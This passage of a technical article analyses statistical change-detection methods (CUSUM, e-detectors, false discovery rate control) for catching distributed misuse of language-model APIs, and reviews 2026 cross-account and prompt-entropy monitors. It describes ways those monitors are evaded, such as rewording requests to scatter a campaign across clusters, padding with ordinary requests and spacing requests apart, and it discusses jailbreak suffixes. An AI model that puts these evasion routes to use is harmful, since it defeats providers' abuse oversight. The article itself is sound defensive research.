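The mixture works well even when the true fraction is some way from 10%. Its advantage was smaller in a later comparison by Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, which simulated 50 streams with a shift of 0.4 standard deviations and an ARL of about 1,000. When 25 streams changed, Mei's sum took 8.0 measurements to detect the change and the mixture took 9.1. When five changed, Mei's sum took 37.2 and the mixture 33.9. Although the ARLs were similar, the mixture raised a false alarm within the first 100 measurements in about 9% of runs, compared with 3% for Mei's sum.

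For the campaign with 3,500 accounts, the mixture would probably improve little on the plain total. After nine hours, a typical campaign account is only 0.9 standard deviations above its baseline, and well over 100,000 ordinary accounts are at least that high by chance, so the method can't separate the two groups that early.

Liu and colleagues leave streams with small CUSUM statistics out of Mei's sum. In *Asymptotic Statistical Properties of Communication-Efficient Quickest Detection Schemes in Sensor Networks*, Zhang and Mei show that with a cut-off of log(100), or 4.6, at most 1% of unaffected streams contribute on average. But if an account shifts by 0.3 standard deviations, its statistic gains only 0.045 an hour and would take about 100 hours to climb from zero to the cut-off. The filter is therefore suitable for detecting a few accounts with large shifts, but not thousands with small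 ones.

Liu and colleagues also object that the mixture needs too much memory because it stores past measurements, whereas Mei's sum stores one number per stream. This matters less for hourly API counts. A provider with a million accounts and a 200-hour window would store 200 million numbers, which fit on one server.

### Deciding which accounts to report

After an alarm on the total, investigators need a list of accounts. The usual measure of error in such a list is the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of reported accounts that haven't changed. The false-positive rate is instead the share of all benign accounts that are reported.

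Dandapanthula and Ramdas prove that a finite ARL and a low FDR conflict. If the ARL is finite, the test will eventually raise an alarm even when no campaign begins. Every flagged account is then benign, so the FDR at that moment is 100%, however long the ARL.

Controlling the FDR at each fixed hour doesn't solve this. In one of their simulations, none of the 100 streams ever changed. An earlier CUSUM-based method that aimed for an FDR of 5% at any given time had an FDR close to 5% at each of the three times they checked. But someone who waited for the first report would have received a false one within 400 measurements in 91% of runs.

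They propose limiting the FDR in proportion to how long the provider expects to monitor, which they call "error over patience". If the limit is α per hour, the FDR is at most α times the expected number of hours before the provider stops and reads the list. Their procedure, e-d-BH, keeps an e-detector for each of K accounts and ranks them from highest to lowest. It reports the top r accounts, where r is the largest number for which the r-th value is at least

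K / (αr)

For an FDR of at most 5% at any stopping time within 720 hours, α is 0.05/720. On the platform with a million accounts, an account reported alone would then need a value of 14.4 billion, but 3,500 accounts reported together would need only about 4.1 million each. For a shift of 0.3 standard deviations, a typical account would reach the lower threshold after roughly two weeks and the higher one after three. The rule also guarantees an ARL of at least 1/α, so false alarms would come at most once every 14,400 hours on average.

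In another simulation, half of 100 streams shifted by 0.5 standard deviations. The e-d-BH procedure needed an average of 77 measurements to identify 80% of the changed streams, while the same e-detectors with a fixed threshold needed 112. Separate tests that did not adjust for the number of streams needed only 68. However, when nothing changed, they raised a false alarm in 97% of runs, compared with 3% for e-d-BH.

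The guarantee holds even when accounts are dependent, as long as each account's e-detector stays valid given every account's past traffic. If one customer's software always sends a request through account A and a matching one through account B an hour later, the baseline for B has to reflect A's recent traffic. Random movements that accounts share within an hour are harmless, but a daily cycle is predictable from past traffic, so the provider has to include it in every baseline.

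Dandapanthula and Ramdas also describe a pooled alarm that doesn't need independence. It goes off when the sum of the e-detectors reaches K/α, which guarantees an ARL of at least 1/α. With a guaranteed ARL of one month, a rough calculation suggests it would take about four days to detect the campaign with 3,500 accounts. That is far slower than the plain total when accounts are independent (nine hours), but faster than the plain total when their correlation is 0.0001 (200 hours).

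### Accounts without a history

All these methods need a baseline for each account, which a new account doesn't have. A distillation account that Anthropic closes within two hours supplies only two measurements. Those measurements would typically have to shift by more than four standard deviations to set off a separate test with an ARL of 720 million hours before the account is closed.

Lee, Chen and Li (2025), in *Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks*, allow streams to join and leave during monitoring. Their method ranks streams similarly to e-d-BH, but divides each stream's evidence by the time since monitoring began. It keeps the FDR below a target at every fixed time, even when streams depend on one another, as long as the choice of streams to monitor doesn't use future data. Lee and colleagues ran a simulation with 100 active streams and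 a shared random influence, replacing each stream after detecting a change in it. With a target of 10%, the highest FDR at any time was 1.3%.

The method doesn't solve the problem of new accounts, however, because the provider must know each stream's baseline from its first measurement. The required evidence also grows with the age of the monitoring system rather than the age of the account. After a year of hourly monitoring, an account opened yesterday would need 8,760 times as much evidence as one tested in the system's first hour.

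A provider could use the typical behaviour of new accounts as a shared baseline, but accounts differ from one another more than most differ from hour to hour. Suppose new accounts average 10 requests an hour, with a standard deviation of 20 between accounts and 5 between one account's own hours. A campaign account sending 36 requests an hour is 26 above average, which is 5.2 standard deviations for an account known to average 10 but only about 1.3 for a new account whose own average is unknown. CUSUM would also count each busy hour as independent evidence, although all of them reflect the account's heavy use, so honest heavy users would set it off too.

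The provider can avoid this by taking one measurement per account and testing the daily count. Suppose 5,000 honest customers open accounts each day and 10% of these accounts are busy, meaning they send more than 30 requests an hour. The daily count of busy new accounts then averages 500, with a standard deviation of 21 if customers act independently. An operator who opens 100 busy accounts in one day raises the count by nearly five standard deviations, even if none of them lasts until the next day.

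### Grouping accounts before testing

Shared payment methods or network addresses may link accounts before they have much traffic history. Suppose these links put all 3,500 campaign accounts in one group of 10,000. If the accounts are independent, the group's total has a standard deviation of 100, so the campaign shifts it by 10.5 standard deviations. If the platform is divided into 100 such groups, each group's test needs an ARL of 72,000 hours to keep false alarms across the platform to one a month. Even with the higher threshold this requires, CUSUM would almost certainly raise an alarm in the first hour.

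Grouping also reduces the effect of a correlation shared by the whole platform. A correlation of 0.0001 doubles the variance of the total for a group of 10,000 accounts and increases it a hundredfold for a million accounts. Even with the doubled variance, the campaign would shift the group's total by 7.4 standard deviations.

Xie and Siegmund measured the benefit of knowing which streams belong together, though for sensors on a grid rather than accounts. The signal affected about ten neighbouring sensors out of 625. A method given the exact pattern of how the signal faded with distance detected it after 25.6 measurements on average, compared with 78.3 for the mixture, which ignored the sensors' positions. They note that in practice the pattern is usually known only approximately.

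Payment and network links can fail to connect accounts run by the same operator. If the operator uses many payment cards and networks, the campaign might fall into 35 groups of 100 accounts. Each group's total then shifts by only 0.3 standard deviations, and a typical group's test takes about 157 hours to detect the shift. Links can also join unrelated customers who buy through the same reseller or run their software in the same data centre.

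Traffic from honest accounts in a group is also likely to be more correlated than traffic from accounts chosen at random. If the accounts belong to one company, a product launch may make them all busy at once. With a correlation of 0.01 between accounts in the group of 10,000, the campaign's shift falls from 10.5 standard deviations to about 1.04, and detection takes about 18 hours. A provider that estimated the variance of the group's total by adding up the accounts' variances would miss this correlation and set the threshold far too low.

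## Two detectors for language-model requests published in 2026

A provider can group requests by what they ask for instead of linking accounts by payment details or network addresses. Brown and colleagues built a cross-account monitor that does this as requests arrive. Alshaalan and Rodrigues run CUSUM along the text of a single prompt. Both detectors add up weak evidence, but both papers report false alarms as false-positive rates instead of an average run length (ARL).

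### How the cross-account monitor works

The monitor handles each request in five steps:

1. A language model reads the request and the conversation so far, and scores them from 0 to 1 for suspicion. A standard monitor stops here.
2. A second model turns the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. The monitor compares the embedding with the centre of every existing cluster. It adds the request to the closest cluster, or opens a new one if none is close enough.
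4. It stores the request and its score in the cluster, drops duplicates, and adds up the *k* highest scores there.
5. If the sum passes a threshold and at least *k* stored requests exceed a minimum score, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether to refuse the current request. A request with a high enough score of its own also triggers this review.

Comparing each request with cluster centres keeps the monitor fast. If a provider had a million stored conversations in 5,000 clusters (assumed numbers), a new request would need 5,000 comparisons instead of a million. Few requests reach the last step, so response times barely change for about 99% of traffic.

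Like CUSUM, the fourth step lets several moderate signals add up to an alarm, but CUSUM also subtracts something for every ordinary measurement, and the monitor doesn't. As a hypothetical example, suppose that ordinary requests in a cluster about network security score 0.1, except for one in 200 that scores 0.6, and that the monitor reviews the cluster when its five highest scores total at least 3. After about 1,000 ordinary requests, the cluster would contain five scores of 0.6 and go to review. A CUSUM with an allowance of 0.2 would gain 0.4 from each of those scores but lose 0.1 with each request that scores 0.1, so it would return to zero after four such requests.

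Six people found this problem while attacking successive versions of the monitor over two months. Ambiguous requests could stay in a cluster's memory too long and cause a high false-positive rate. Brown and colleagues responded by removing duplicates and showing the language model only the most suspicious entries, which keeps weak old evidence out of the review. But the published algorithm never discards an entry because of its age, so an old request with a high score can stay.

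CUSUM's reset has a drawback too. In the example, an operator who mixed four ordinary requests into the cluster for every suspicious one would keep CUSUM near zero, but such padding would not affect a sum of the highest scores. A provider could compromise by deleting entries after, say, a month, but would then miss a campaign that sent its suspicious requests more than a month apart.

The monitor also keeps no baseline for each cluster, so it isn't strictly a change-point test. It treats a cluster that has contained honest security work for months the same as one that filled up yesterday with the same scores.

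The researchers tuned the monitor's thresholds on conversations they had set aside for the purpose. This shows how often the monitor errs on similar traffic, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum time between false alarms. The traffic may also change. Xie argues that exchangeability is hard to justify for deployed language models.

### Fifty attacks in simulated traffic

Brown and colleagues tested the monitor by hiding 50 distributed attacks among benign conversations from public collections of coding-agent and web-chat records. They repeated the test five times with fresh samples of benign traffic. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests, and they measured the false-positive rate as the share of benign conversations in which it refused a request.

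| Benign conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Campaigns caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Cross-account | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |

The cross-account monitor is better in every comparison. At a false-positive rate of 1.47%, its lead of about 11 percentage points is five or six campaigns out of 50. The size of that lead is uncertain because the five repetitions measure variation from the benign sample but not from the choice of attacks. At a false-positive rate of 4.30%, the monitor caught 85% of campaigns and also intervened earlier, with a reported delay of 25.4 harmful steps, compared with 37.2 for a standard monitor that caught 68.3%. Part of that improvement comes from missing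 fewer campaigns, because the researchers counted a missed campaign's full length as its delay.

The monitor was less accurate when there was more benign traffic. With ten benign conversations per attack conversation, it caught 81% to 87% of campaigns at false-positive rates of about 2% to 3%. With 100, it caught 85% at a false-positive rate of 4.30%. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor's advantage narrows as benign traffic grows, and a real platform could have far more benign traffic than they tested. On the platform assumed earlier, with a billion exchanges a day, an espionage campaign sending 5,000 requests would account for one exchange in 200,000.

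The simulated traffic probably also had fewer borderline cases than a real platform would. The test policy treated hacking exercises as misuse, and the reviewing model's instructions include a warning that this policy can block legitimate defensive work. Professional security testers send many requests that resemble such exercises. However, GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from April 2025, made every judgement in the test, and a newer model might distinguish professional testing from these exercises more reliably.

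The red team also found that rewording requests could scatter one campaign over several neighbouring clusters and delay the review. The researchers now match each request to a set of related clusters instead of only the closest. In the same exercise, the monitor caught people who kept prompting the model to ignore its safeguards, because they reused variants of the same text in new sessions and under new user names. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions, but within a single conversation the flagging rate stopped rising after the first few thousand tokens.

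### What 1.47% means on a large platform

If a platform handles a million benign conversations a day (an assumed number), a false-positive rate of 1.47% means 14,700 of them will include a wrong refusal. If the errors were random, a customer with 20 conversations a day would have a 26% chance of at least one wrong refusal daily. But the errors would probably affect mostly security professionals, some of whom might find the model unusable.

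For comparison, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that an earlier set of classifiers had a refusal rate of 0.38% on production traffic and increased computing costs by 23%, which made them less practical to deploy. The rate of 1.47% is nearly four times as high, although it comes from a different kind of traffic. The standard monitor also had a rate of 1.47% in the same comparison, so reading across accounts didn't cause the high rate.

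Most of the refusals would also be wrong. With 100 benign conversations for each attack conversation, a million benign conversations come with 10,000 attacks. Even if the monitor refused something in all 10,000, about 60% of the conversations with a refusal would be benign. With only 100 attack conversations a day, over 99% would be benign. The provider could instead use the flags to choose conversations for a slower check, but it would still have 14,700 benign conversations to check each day.

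A provider that wanted an ARL for the clusters could replace the sum of the highest scores with an e-detector. Suppose the expected score of an ordinary request, given the earlier ones, is at most 0.1. The multiplier could then be 1 + 5(*s* − 0.1), where *s* is the request's score. A campaign with scores of about 0.3 would double the e-CUSUM with each request and reach a threshold of 10,000 after 14 requests. If the platform had 1,000 clusters with 1,000 requests a day each, a threshold of 30 million would keep false alarms to about one a month across all of them, and the campaign would reach it after 25 requests.

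The guarantee requires only eleven extra requests, but the ceiling of 0.1 would have to hold in every cluster. Honest security testers might well average 0.3 in theirs. The provider would then have to raise the ceiling for that cluster, which is where the campaign in this example was most likely to land, and the campaign would go undetected. These figures are all assumptions and don't account for random variation in the scores.

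### A CUSUM inside one prompt

Alshaalan and Rodrigues look for text that an attacker adds to the end of a request to get past a model's safeguards. An automated search produces this text, and newer searches keep it fluent, so it no longer stands out as gibberish.

Their detector uses the model's own uncertainty. As a language model reads a prompt, it gives every possible next token a probability. The entropy of those probabilities is

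H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where the sum runs over every token *v* in the model's vocabulary. Entropy is zero if the model is certain what comes next, 0.69 if two tokens are equally likely, and 6.9 if a thousand are. Alshaalan and Rodrigues found that entropy in ordinary requests resembles entropy in the system prompt, the fixed instructions that a developer puts before every user's message. The added text often raises it and keeps it raised.

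The system prompt therefore supplies the baseline. The detector uses the median of the prompt's entropies as the centre and the median distance from that centre, multiplied by 1.4826, as the spread. The multiplier makes the spread equal to the standard deviation when the data are normal. Medians are robust, meaning that a few extreme values barely affect them. If five entropies were 1, 2, 2, 3 and 9, the centre would be 2 and the spread about 1.5, while the mean and standard deviation would be 3.4 and 3.2. A user's token with an entropy of 5 would then be about two spreads above the centre, but only half a standard deviation above the mean.

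CUSUM adds up these standardised values along the user's message and raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold *h*. It estimates that the added text starts at the token after the last reset. Because the baseline comes from the system prompt, the detector can test even the first request from a new account, but it still has to be calibrated on benign prompts that resemble real traffic. Alshaalan and Rodrigues warn that if benign prompts change a lot, the detector could become less accurate or need recalibrating.

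For the main test, the researchers collected 1,012 attack prompts from five attack families and 1,012 benign prompts. They chose the benign prompts to match the fluent attacks in perplexity, a measure of how surprising a whole text is to the model. This made overall perplexity useless as a detector. They compared CUSUM with windowed detectors, which average the surprise over windows of 1 to 20 tokens and score a prompt by its most surprising window.

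The reported classification scores are F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and AUROC, the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random benign prompt. On six open models, CUSUM's F1 ranged from 0.77 to 0.85, while the best windowed detector for each model scored 0.74 to 0.83. The F1 gap was widest on LLaMA-2-7B, at 0.82 against 0.74, and was close to zero on Vicuna-7B, where the windowed detector had the higher AUROC.

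Adding up evidence across tokens mattered more than the choice between entropy and token surprise. On LLaMA-2-7B, CUSUM scored 0.82 with entropy and 0.87 with surprise, while a one-token window scored 0.70 and 0.73. The researchers kept entropy because the system prompt gives a natural baseline for it.

CUSUM no longer outperformed the windowed detectors on attacks it hadn't been tuned for. When the researchers set the threshold without one attack family and then tested on that family, CUSUM's average F1 was between 0.45 and 0.49, compared with 0.47 to 0.51 for the windowed detectors. Much of the drop from the main test may come from the mix of prompts, though that doesn't explain why CUSUM's advantage disappeared. With 200 attacks and 1,012 benign prompts instead of equal numbers, the F1 of a detector that caught 85% of attacks and wrongly flagged 22% of benign prompts would fall from 0.82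 to about 0.57.

About 20% of the prompts that set off the detector's alarm on LLaMA-2-7B were benign. If half of all the prompts tested were benign, that share and an F1 of 0.82 imply a false-positive rate of roughly 22%. Alshaalan and Rodrigues report similar rates, 18% to 29%, on a separate dataset. At those rates, a million benign prompts a day would produce 180,000 to 290,000 false alarms.

Such rates rule out automatic refusals, but the paper also proposes using the detector to decide which prompts to send to LLaMA Guard, a slower safety classifier. Each check takes about half a second, so a false alarm adds only that much computing time. In a stream of 17,297 prompts, 4.2% of them attacks, this screening avoided 34% to 42% of the classifier's work without reducing its F1. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a similar arrangement, in which a probe of Claude's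 internal activity uses little compute to screen all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier.

### No allowance and no independence

Alshaalan and Rodrigues don't report an ARL. They state that entropy isn't a log-likelihood ratio and that successive tokens depend strongly on one another, so CUSUM's guarantees on false alarms and delay don't apply to their detector.

The main tests also use an allowance of zero, so the statistic doesn't tend to fall on ordinary text if that text has the same average entropy as the system prompt. For independent, normally distributed values, a threshold of 5 then gives an ARL of 38 tokens instead of 938, just as it did for hourly counts whose growth cancelled out the allowance. The ARL also grows with the square of the threshold instead of exponentially. Restoring an ARL of 938 requires a threshold of about 29.5, and the test then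 needs 30 tokens instead of about ten to detect a shift of one standard deviation.

A statistic with no downward drift also tends to reach higher values in longer prompts. Under the same assumptions, its typical maximum is about 12 in a benign prompt of 100 tokens and 25 in one of 400. The researchers matched their two groups of prompts on perplexity, not length, so if the attack prompts were longer, length may explain part of the detector's success. An allowance of −0.5 makes the statistic climb on text that matches the baseline. This setting improved F1 on all six models, as one would expect if length helped detection. But benign prompts may have had lower entropy than the system prompts, in which case the statistic would have fallen on ordinary text even with this allowance.

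*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also subtracts only the benign average in its CUSUM, which runs across the turns of a conversation. The resulting zero drift does less harm there because the conversations are short. The paper reports false-positive rates of 6.6% to 8.0%.

Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, measured how much dependence between tokens can affect a detector's ARL. The detector looks for the point where a model's answer starts to include made-up claims, using scores from a neural network that carries information over from earlier tokens. On clean text, neighbouring scores had a correlation of 0.94. If the scores had been independent, raising the threshold by 2.4 would have multiplied the ARL by ten, but the measured relationship between threshold and ARL implies that this would take a rise of about 52. Raw entropies are probably less correlated,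 because this carry-over smooths the network's scores, but a provider would have to measure their correlation before trusting any formula for the ARL.

### False-positive rates and run lengths

Itkin does report an ARL, but a low false-alarm rate per token can still mean that many clean texts are flagged. One of the paper's main settings has an ARL of 100 tokens, or a false-alarm rate of 1% per token. If false alarms came at a steady rate, roughly 70% of clean texts would contain at least one, since the texts are about 120 tokens long. The true share is probably lower because correlated scores make alarms bunch together, but it would still be far above 1%. Keeping it to 1% would take an ARL of about 12,000 tokens.

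With that ARL, the false-positive rate would still depend on length. A prompt of 2,000 tokens, such as one with a code file attached, would have a 15% chance of a false alarm. A false-positive rate measured on short questions is therefore a poor estimate of the rate on programmers' prompts.

The same confusion arises when a provider repeats an ordinary significance test on a stream. *Who Drifted* (2026) applied a test at the 5% level after every new observation in streams of scores from systems that evaluate language models. On streams where nothing changed, the test raised a false alarm 67% of the time with one dataset and 75% with the other. Each test on its own had a 5% false-alarm rate, but every repetition added another chance of a false alarm.

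A method that *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) attributes to Sadhuka and colleagues offers a guarantee between the two. It limits the probability of ever flagging a good sequence, whatever its length. Applied to misuse, it would divide the probability of a conversation's scores so far under misuse by their probability under benign use, and flag the conversation when the ratio reached 100. If the benign probabilities were right, at most 1% of benign conversations would ever be flagged, whether they lasted three turns or 3,000. This is Wald's test with no lower threshold, run once per conversation. Because the limit applies to each conversation separately, a million benign conversations a day could still produce 10,000 false flags.

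The provider would need a false-positive rate of one in 30 million to get only one wrong flag a month at that volume, and neither detector comes close to that rate. By contrast, a CUSUM on one hourly count has the same ARL at any volume, as long as its baseline and spread are correct.

A provider can use both measures in one system by running CUSUM on the number of conversations flagged each hour. At a million benign conversations a day and a false-positive rate of 1.47%, the monitor would wrongly flag about 612 an hour, with a standard deviation of about 25 if the errors were independent. A campaign that added 50 flagged conversations an hour would shift the count by two standard deviations, and the standard CUSUM, with an ARL of 39 days, would detect it in about four hours. If the ordinary rate of flags varied by 5% from hour to hour, and the provider allowed for that, detection would take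 about seven hours. Only the 1.47% was measured, and it comes from simulated traffic. On a real platform, a new coding tool popular with security testers could add 50 flagged conversations an hour without any campaign.
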